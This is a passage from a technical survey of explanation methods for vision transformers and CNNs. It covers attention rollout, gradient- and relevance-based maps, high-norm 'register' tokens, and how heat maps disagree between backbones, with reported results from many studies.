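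This calculation doesn't use the head or a class score, so the maps for "fox" and "dog" are identical. Replacing the head with one trained for a different task would not change them.

The derivation treats a token's value as the token itself, so it leaves out the value vectors that caused the problem in the earlier example. It also assumes that all heads matter equally, that attention and the residual connection always contribute half each, and that the feed-forward networks change nothing. All the numbers are positive, so evidence for a class cannot cancel evidence against it. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because of their simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout as describing how attention passes information on, not how the network's internal vectors change.

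Their own tests gave mixed results. In one, a six-layer text model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the maps for the CLS token. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

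### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about attention maps for text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use a single attention layer to weight the words. One network judged a film review to be negative, with its attention concentrated on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that if such different weights lead to the same answer, it is misleading to present one set as the reason for it.

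They also compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. They suspected that the recurrent network's vector for one word already contained information about the others, so a weight on "waste" was not a weight on that word alone. A vision transformer mixes its patch tokens in a similar way. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

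Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them. No trained model was known to produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

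They then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On the film reviews, such a model classified as well as the original, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906 compared with 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is 0.693. So even a properly trained model could make nearly the same predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

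In another test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently emphasized informative words. This is good evidence that the weights were meaningful, but it does not establish that the original model based its decision on those words.

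Much of this dispute is now dated. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, pointed out that it mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, and asked why anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered would not use a method designed to show this. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) still defended attention as a proxy for explanation in text classification, but acknowledged that its analysis had not connected the model's input to its output.

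Recent work tends to treat attention as a record of how a model routes information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that were told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, its mention in the instruction received almost the same average attention whether the model went on to use it (0.011) or avoid it (0.012). For vision, Eshghi and colleagues state in their review that attention alone is not an explanation. Researchers still build explanations from attention, but they usually add information about the class.

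### Weighting attention by gradients

The simplest way to add the class is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score s with respect to that weight:

contribution of token i ≈ aᵢ · ∂s/∂aᵢ

In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the gradients are 0 and 5, so the products, 0 and 1, equal the contributions exactly. In a real network the formula is only approximate, because later steps are not linear. It also treats each weight as if it could change on its own, so it ignores the competition between patches.

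A method called SAW covers the whole network by multiplying attention by its gradient in every layer and then applying rollout. The resulting map differs between classes, but like a class activation map, it can change when every class score shifts by the same amount, even though that shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. In a linear layer with inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼᵢ, the relevance Rᵢ of each output is shared out in proportion to what each input added:

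Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) · Rᵢ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, which researchers call conservation.

Transformers cause two problems for the usual relevance rule. A residual connection may add 1,000 and −999 to get 1, and the rule assigns them relevances of 1,000 and −999, which are far larger than all the others. Attention multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the image, and the rule gives the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) solved both problems by rescaling the relevances of the two parts so that they add up to the amount passed back to them.

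Their method then replaces the attention matrix of each layer with

Āₗ = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)

Here ∇Aₗ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, Rₗ is the relevance of those weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Keeping only the positive products removes evidence against the class. Multiplying the matrices of all layers, as in rollout, gives a matrix whose CLS row is the map.

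They tested it on ViT-B with ImageNet photographs, using a version of the deletion test that records the network's accuracy. A second run masked the least relevant pixels first, where a good map should keep accuracy high for longer. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn object outlines. The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves and the average overlap with the outlines, in percent.

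| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Most of the improvement over plain attention appears even when only the last layer is used, so it comes mainly from adding gradients and relevance. The overlap, which measures plausibility, improves more over rollout than the masking scores do.

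In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived separate rules for the operations inside a transformer block. Where attention multiplies a weight by a value, each factor receives half of the relevance. In the running example, the second patch's contribution of 1 becomes 0.5 for its value and 0.5 for its attention weight. The weight's share then passes back through a linear approximation of the softmax to the queries and keys that produced the weight. Achtibat and colleagues report that their explanations were more faithful than those from existing methods on three language models and on vision transformers.

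The softmax step may be a weak point of AttnLRP. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared relevance with the effect of removing one word at a time. The two agreed better when propagation bypassed the softmax, as in CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all relevance through the values. Removing a patch or word changes the attention weights, as the example with 0.6 and 0.2 showed, but AttnLRP's rule apparently estimates that effect poorly. The test used text, so the result may differ for images.

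### Class-discriminative attention maps

Brocki and colleagues' own method, the class-discriminative attention map (CDAM), needs no special propagation rules. It takes the tokens entering the last attention layer and multiplies each by the gradient of the class score:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · ∂s/∂Tᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is entry j of token i. Positive CDAM values count as evidence for the class and negative ones as evidence against it. A token affects the score both through its value and through the attention weights, so the formula expands into two parts. Brocki and colleagues found that patches without attention always had a CDAM value of zero. This suggests the map is roughly the attention weight times the effect of the patch's value on the class, although they had no theoretical argument for why the other part should vanish.

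The comparison used 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 with several objects. The fidelity score is the area between two curves that track the class score as pixels are blurred, one starting with the least important pixels and the other with the most important. Class sensitivity is a map's fidelity score minus that of a map made for another object in the picture. Higher is better in every column.

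| Map | Fidelity, ordinary photographs | Fidelity, several objects | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 771 | 393 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 957 | 643 | 293 |
| CDAM | 623 | 632 | 739 |
| Smooth CDAM | 890 | 827 | 823 |

Smooth CDAM repeatedly adds a little noise to the tokens and averages the resulting maps. The gains are large when a picture contains several objects and the class matters most. On ordinary photographs, plain CDAM did worse than the attention map it was meant to improve, perhaps because highlighting the main object is usually enough.

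CDAM traces the output back only as far as the last attention layer. By then the tokens have already mixed information from across the image, so a positive value in one place may reflect evidence from another.

### Filtering the attention heads

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) argues that attention explains well enough once the noise is filtered out. Its method, RFEM, applies rollout to each head separately instead of averaging the heads. In each resulting matrix, it sets values at least K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. It then adds up the filtered matrices, weighting each by the largest value in its head before filtering. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies attention by its gradient before the rollout, which produces a different map for each class.

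On photographs of Mexican buildings, they measured insertion and deletion scores and the correlation between the maps and where people looked:

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation with gaze | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.848 | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.011 |
| RFEM | 0.867 | 0.323 | 0.450 | 0.012 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.878 | 0.282 | 0.489 | 0.030 |
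| AttnLRP | 0.552 | 0.315 | 0.417 | 0.090 |

The advantage almost disappeared on everyday scenes with several objects, where deletion scores were 0.324 for rollout, 0.321 for RFEM-Class and 0.312 for AttnLRP. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, AttnLRP had the best combined masking score, 8.69 against 8.33 for RFEM-Class. Ayyar and colleagues have therefore shown that their method is fast and scores competitively, but not that it is consistently more faithful.

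The filter relies on rare, strong attention being informative, but some vision transformers attend most strongly to empty background, and a threshold would keep those patches. RFEM also keeps the heads separate, multiplying head 1 of the first layer by head 1 of the second, and so on, even though heads are numbered arbitrarily. Renumbering the heads in one layer, along with the weights that merge them, would leave every output unchanged but could change the map. Ordinary rollout avoids this by averaging the heads first.

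### Transformers that these methods do not fit

Rollout needs attention matrices that connect all the patches and a CLS token from which to read the result. Many newer backbones lack one or both. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a different calculation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore used rollout for its ViT but not for its Swin.

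Relevance propagation can fail on these backbones without visible signs. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five of them by using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The total relevance either fell to zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper size. The maps still located objects well, because even a map whose values sum to zero has a brightest point.

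Their replacement, HiLRP, sorts a network's operations into four types: linear maps, products of two quantities that depend on the image, normalisations, and rearrangements of tokens. Each type has one rule that preserves the total, so a new backbone needs a new rule only if it contains a new type of operation. The same rules can therefore produce relevance maps for both ViT and Swin. But conserving the total does not guarantee that the shares are right, since a map that gave every patch an equal share of the class score would conserve it too. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also compared their maps with Shapley values, which measure how much each region changes the output when it is added to many different selections of the other regions.

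## Why do some vision transformers attend strongly to empty background?

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens over plain background lose most of the information about their own patches during processing and take on another role. They appear in the attention map as isolated bright squares on sky, wall or road, sometimes brighter than anything on the object. These squares can correctly show where the CLS token took information from but still mislead a viewer about which part of the image mattered.

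### High-norm tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of these squares in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They had noticed that LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, worked well on DINO, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, but poorly on its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background that DINO's lacked. The same spots appeared in the maps of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from class labels.

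The spots coincided with tokens whose vectors had unusually high norms, or lengths. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them, whereas OpenCLIP and DeiT-III showed spots even at the smaller "base" size. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible.

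High-norm tokens mostly formed on patches that looked almost the same as their four neighbours, as patches of plain background do. They were also more common near the image border. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers tending to centre the object, so it is a different effect from the padding patterns of convolutional networks. The released DINOv2 also had vertical stripes where high-norm tokens were frequent. These came from a fault in how the training code resized the vectors that mark each patch's position, and they disappeared when the fault was corrected.

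### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what a high-norm token contains. Probes are simple linear models that predict something from a single token of the frozen network. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, except for the pixel error, where lower is better.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
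| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| Error in reconstructing its pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A token over empty road could therefore identify the car almost as well as the CLS token could. Because the road looks the same under any car, the information must have reached the token through attention. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about storage, but they can't show that the network uses the stored information.

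### Registers

Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to supply the working space that the network may need. Registers contain nothing from the image, and the network learns their starting values. They take part in attention like any other token, and the network discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but most experiments used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

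The high norms and the stored information both moved from the patches to the registers. On the aircraft probe, a model's single register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% scored by high-norm patches in a model without registers. The next table compares models trained with and without registers. Segmentation is the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the last column is the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly.

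| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Adding registers hardly changed accuracy but greatly improved object discovery in two of the three models. For the third, OpenCLIP, the object discovery method LOST used the value vectors. Even without registers, these lacked the spots visible in the keys and queries. OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens therefore attract attention, but their abnormality seems to be missing from the values that attention passes on.

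Other remedies change the attention calculation itself. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a learned bias to the attention did not remove some of the high-norm patches that registers removed.

### Moving the tokens in a trained network

Registers normally require training a network from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by finding the neurons that produce the high norms. In the base-size OpenCLIP, some patches' norms rose abruptly after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the CLS token then attended strongly to these patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on them. The large DINOv2 showed the same pattern at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

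Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. To find them automatically, they averaged each neuron's activity over the high-norm positions of many images and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They then copied each register neuron's highest activity to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activity to zero everywhere else. This moved both the high norm and the attention to that patch, and the researchers could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, which is good evidence that the register neurons cause the spots.

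Moving the high activations from the image patches into an added token, which started as all zeros, produced a cleaner attention map. With this untrained register, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for OpenCLIP and 86.3% for DINOv2. The success rate of LOST, an object-discovery method, rose from 32.2% to 53.8% with DINOv2, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens to a patch when its token becomes high-norm. A misleading word written on an object made the original CLIP model misclassify it 50.5% of the time. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the word, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the word's pixels (7.6%). So a bright spot in an attention map can mark a place whose pixels the network has largely stopped using.

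### Attention artefacts and feature-map artefacts

Darcet and colleagues used "artefact" both for spots in attention maps and for high-norm tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. An attention artefact is a patch that receives disproportionate attention from the CLS token, and a feature-map artefact is a patch whose output token has an abnormally high norm. ("Feature map" here means a map of token norms, not the grid of one learned feature.) In the giant DINOv2, both kinds occur at nearly the same patches, but the large DINOv2 has strong attention artefacts at patches with ordinary output norms.

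Part of this mismatch may come from measuring token norms at different points in the network. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest patch norm in the large DINOv2 drops in the last layer, so they looked for high-norm tokens one layer earlier. The last attention map depends on the tokens that enter the last layer, whereas Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the tokens that leave it. A token could have a very high norm when it attracts attention and a lower one by the time it appears in the feature map.

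The reassessment also found high-norm tokens in models with fewer than 300 million parameters. The base-size OpenCLIP model had higher norms than the much larger "huge" version. DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models had clean feature maps, so size alone does not explain which models produce these tokens.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on ImageNet photographs. They counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as high-norm. This rule always selects some tokens, even in a model with no clear outliers, such as the small DINOv2. They also included two hierarchical models, Swin and PVT, which shrink their token grids from stage to stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a single token.

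| Model | Class, ordinary token | Class, high-norm token | Position, ordinary token | Position, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.04 | 68.33 | 45.48 | 7.60 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.22 | 69.48 | 6.76 | 8.19 |
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.18 | 78.96 | 7.53 | 7.05 |
| DINOv2, small | 55.61 | 57.00 | 28.05 | 19.18 |
| Swin, small | 74.12 | 76.16 | 19.44 | 13.38 |
| PVT, b2 | 69.29 | 63.54 | 37.84 | 100.00 |

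The first three models fit the original account fairly well, because their high-norm tokens predict the class clearly better than ordinary tokens do. In the giant DINOv2, artefact patches were about 2.5 times more likely than ordinary patches to lie in low-information areas, and OpenCLIP and DeiT-III showed a similar tendency. In the small DINOv2, artefact patches were less likely than ordinary ones to lie in these areas.

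This explanation does not hold for the two hierarchical models, Swin and PVT. Swin's high-norm tokens cluster on meaningful regions, and their pixels can be reconstructed from them slightly better than from ordinary tokens. PVT's high-norm tokens are less useful than ordinary ones for predicting the class, but a probe can predict their position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial order. A simpler explanation may be that PVT's final grid has only 49 cells, so 2% of its tokens is about one per image. If that token is nearly always in the same cell, a probe can guess its position without any information from the token.

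A spot can also come from the position embedding, the vector that encodes each patch's position. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that a robot's control network kept attending to fixed cells of its camera images. In SigLIP, the pretrained image encoder, a few cells had position embeddings with extreme norms, one of them 313 against a mean of 22. Newly added registers did not take over the role of these cells by themselves, so the developers had to transfer it by editing the parameters. If a spot stays in the same cell whatever the image shows, the position embedding is probably the cause.

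### Does the network use what these tokens carry?

An attention head must distribute all its attention weight even when it has nothing useful to add. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of tokens that attract most of a head's attention. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them changes almost nothing. Others have value vectors of normal length, and attending to them adds nearly the same vector to every token in the image.

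Their interventions on trained networks confirmed the difference. Setting a token's value to zero had little effect for the first kind but substantially changed the final patch tokens for the second. However, swapping in the corresponding value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. So even the tokens that had an effect mostly supplied a constant that had little to do with the picture.

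When Jiang and colleagues set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero, without moving their activity elsewhere, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one fixed key and one fixed value, averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. OpenCLIP evidently needs something to attend to. But since the same constants worked for every image, it did not need the image-specific information that probes can find in the tokens where these neurons are active.

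The giant DINOv2 seems to be different. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that its highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, which would suggest that the register is constant. However, a few enormous entries dominate that figure, and the network scales them down just before attention, so entries that vary with the image could still affect attention. When Lappe and Giese restricted the CLS token's attention in the last layer to either the registers or the patches, the registers alone reproduced the giant model's normal output better than the patches alone. This does not contradict the finding by Fesser and colleagues, who measured effects on patch tokens rather than on the CLS token.

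In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue instead that high-norm tokens carry texture and background structure. Disrupting the features they found in these tokens changed the network's representation by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. But they studied one layer of the small DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no feature-map artefacts, so their "high-norm" tokens may have been ordinary ones.

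When a token over blank sky carries information about a fox elsewhere in the image, a last-layer attention map that highlights the sky correctly shows which token the CLS token got that information from. But it highlights the wrong part of the image, because the information came from the fox. Replacing the sky with a different plain sky should barely affect the output, while covering the fox would affect it much more.

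In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) took a base-size transformer trained on ImageNet and scored each patch by how similar its final token was to the CLS token. The highest scores were mostly in the background. Covering the highest-scoring patches in the input did not reduce accuracy, even when they made up more than half the image, whereas covering the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply. These scores measure similarity, not attention, but they show that information about an object can end up in tokens far from it.

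Adding registers did not make the highest-scoring patch more likely to fall on the object. That patch lay inside the box around the object in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3%. A transformer without bright spots can therefore still hold much of its information about the object in patches outside it.

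### Are the cleaner maps more faithful?

Registers have made attention maps tidier, but these studies do not show that the maps became more faithful. Darcet and colleagues judged them by eye and by how well LOST found objects. Jiang and colleagues turned the maps into outlines and compared these with outlines drawn by people, which measures plausibility:

| Model | Overlap with outlines (%) | Correctly labelled pixels (%) |
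|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2, untrained register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, untrained register | 40.0 | 74.2 |

Even plausibility did not improve consistently. Trained registers reduced the overlap but increased the share of correct pixels, and the untrained register did the opposite for OpenCLIP.

A cleaned map would probably do better on the deletion score, because it no longer ranks empty sky first. None of these comparisons included that test, though, and a cleaned map can mislead. Suppose the CLS token gives 0.6 of its attention to a register, 0.3 to the fox and 0.1 to the rest of the picture. Because a register has no position in the image, software leaves it out and rescales the remaining weights. The fox becomes the brightest area, and viewers can't tell from the map that most of the attention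 went to the register.

Lappe and Giese found that in the small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers, the CLS token attended mainly to patches, and the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the large and giant versions, it attended more to the registers, and a classifier that received only the patches' contribution did poorly. For one image with a clean, convincing attention map, the patches' contribution to the giant model's last attention layer had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total output, so the two were essentially unrelated. Not every image gave such an extreme result.

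Removing the registers would not solve the problem. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, the last layer's output came mostly from the CLS token's previous vector, carried forward by the residual connection. Attention maps don't show this contribution. Lappe and Giese found no such gap between the patches and the output in the small and base models.

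## How much do maps differ between backbones trained for the same task?

Two backbones trained for the same task can produce fairly similar heat maps or almost unrelated ones. In recent comparisons, the average correlation between their maps ranged from 0.74 for photographs of birds to about zero for chest X-rays. These figures depend on the pictures, the mapping method and the measure of agreement as well as the backbones. They are hard to interpret without knowing how well the maps from two training runs of the same backbone agree.

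### Measures of agreement

Researchers have not settled on one measure for comparing heat maps, and *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) found several in earlier work. Pearson correlation measures whether two maps rise and fall together across the whole picture, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated maps. Spearman correlation does the same using the pixels' ranks instead of their values. Top-5% overlap takes the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. Two maps that share half of their brightest pixels therefore score 0.33, and two random maps score about 0.03.

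Correlation and overlap can disagree completely. Suppose a picture has 20 regions, so that the top 5% is a single region, and three models give these maps:

| Map | Region 1 | Region 2 | Regions 3 to 10 | Regions 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Maps A and B have a Pearson correlation of 0.998 but a top-5% overlap of 0, because their brightest regions differ. Maps A and C have an overlap of 1 but a correlation of −0.83, because they agree only on the brightest region. Correlation is more useful for checking whether two models rely on the same half of the image, and overlap is more useful for someone who will look only at the brightest region.

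A third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), comes from research on image quality. For maps x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, Daroya and colleagues compute it as

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. The constants C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.03 prevent division by very small numbers, but they also raise the score when both maps are mostly blank. If two maps each have 1% of their pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, with no bright pixels in common, their SSIM is still 0.60, even though their correlation is −0.01 and their overlap is 0.

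### Equally good models with different explanations

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but explain it differently. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model f of a given type whose loss L, or average error, is close to that of the best model f*:

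L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that a practical version of this definition measures loss on data not used to train the models.

Models in such a set can share an architecture. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks. The networks in each pool differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. For images, they used a small ResNet on pictures of clothing and everyday objects. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks that were nearly as good as the best one, but those few disagreed more in their predictions, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ. To compare explanations, they used only pairs of networks that gave the same answer for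 the same input, and found that even these could rely on different features.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that the random seed used in training had a large effect on maps for chest X-rays. They repeatedly trained a DenseNet-121 to detect edema, or fluid in the lungs, and made maps with SHAP. The networks had similar accuracy, at 75.7% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network a map came from. They defined consistency as 1 − 2|M − 0.5|, where M is the classifier's accuracy, and averaged it over the pairs. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. DenseNet-121 scored 0.33, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. With integrated gradients instead of SHAP, consistency was 0.20.

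These scores show whether two networks' maps differ systematically but give little indication of how much, so they do not mean that the maps had only a third or a fifth of their content in common. If one network's maps were always very slightly brighter in a single corner, a classifier could separate them perfectly from the other's, and consistency would be 0 even with a correlation of nearly 1. On handwritten digits, the support vector machine, an older method, scored 0.94, while a ResNet-18 scored 0. The support vector machine's high score is not very surprising, because its training has essentially one best solution, which every run finds.

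### Six backbones that predict how authentic an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared maps within and between backbones in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. Five of the six backbones, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3, were trained on labelled photographs. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet-50 trained without labels. They froze all six and trained only a small head on each to predict the average rating. They did this ten times per backbone, with different starting weights and training-validation splits.

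The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63. Because the raters disagreed, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then made maps for 138 test pictures with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The next table gives the average agreement between maps from different heads on the same backbone.

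| Backbone | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, top-5% overlap | LIME, correlation | LIME, top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Heads that made similar predictions did not always produce similar maps. The predictions of different EfficientNetB3 heads correlated at 0.85 and those of different VGG16 heads at 0.84, but the top-5% overlap of their Grad-CAM maps was 0.46 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.81 for VGG16. Agreement between maps also did not indicate that a prediction was right, since the pictures with the most consistent maps did not have significantly smaller prediction errors for any backbone.

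Agreement between backbones was much lower. With Grad-CAM, average correlations were weak to moderate. DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, ResNet152 and Barlow Twins tended to agree somewhat with one another, while the two VGG networks' maps differed from theirs. With LIME, correlations were low throughout, and the two VGG networks agreed most closely with each other.

A third method, pixel masking, blacks out squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels at every position and records how far the predicted rating falls. The maps from different backbones had average correlations near zero, except for VGG16 and VGG19, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.35. The correlations varied widely between pictures, though, and for some pictures they exceeded 0.5.

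The LIME result is probably the best evidence that the backbone itself matters. LIME maps from different heads on one backbone correlated at 0.76 to 0.88, so the method is stable enough to show agreement where it exists. Pixel masking has no same-backbone comparison, because processing a single picture for all the models would have taken hours. Its near-zero correlations could therefore partly reflect noise that would also appear between two heads on the same backbone. However, LIME's simple models explained only 44 to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions, on average.

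For Grad-CAM, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each backbone's ten maps before comparing backbones. Averaging removes much of the random variation between heads, so that variation is unlikely to explain the weak agreement between backbones.

### Backbones that tracked image quality

The two VGG networks seem to have predicted authenticity from a different property of the pictures. The people who rated authenticity also rated the pictures' quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by detecting blur and distortion.

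VGG16's predictions correlated with the quality ratings at 0.61, and the quality ratings correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.84. If the predictions were related to authenticity only through quality, they would correlate with it at about 0.84 × 0.61, or 0.51. The actual correlation was 0.54, so they had almost no relationship with authenticity beyond the one through quality. For Barlow Twins, the same calculation gives 0.50, but the actual correlation was 0.62. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured the relationship beyond quality properly with a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of quality from both the authenticity ratings and the predictions.

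| Backbone | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Partial correlation with authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The values for the two VGG networks do not differ significantly from zero. Yet both networks predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3, which picked up something specific to authenticity. All six networks relied mostly on what authenticity and quality have in common, so they differ only in degree.

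This fits the maps, since those of the two VGG networks agreed best with each other under pixel masking and LIME. It would mean that two groups of models use different evidence for the same task. But the VGG networks also share a design, and their Grad-CAM grids are finer than those of the other four (14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7), so their reliance on quality may not be the only reason their maps differ from the others.

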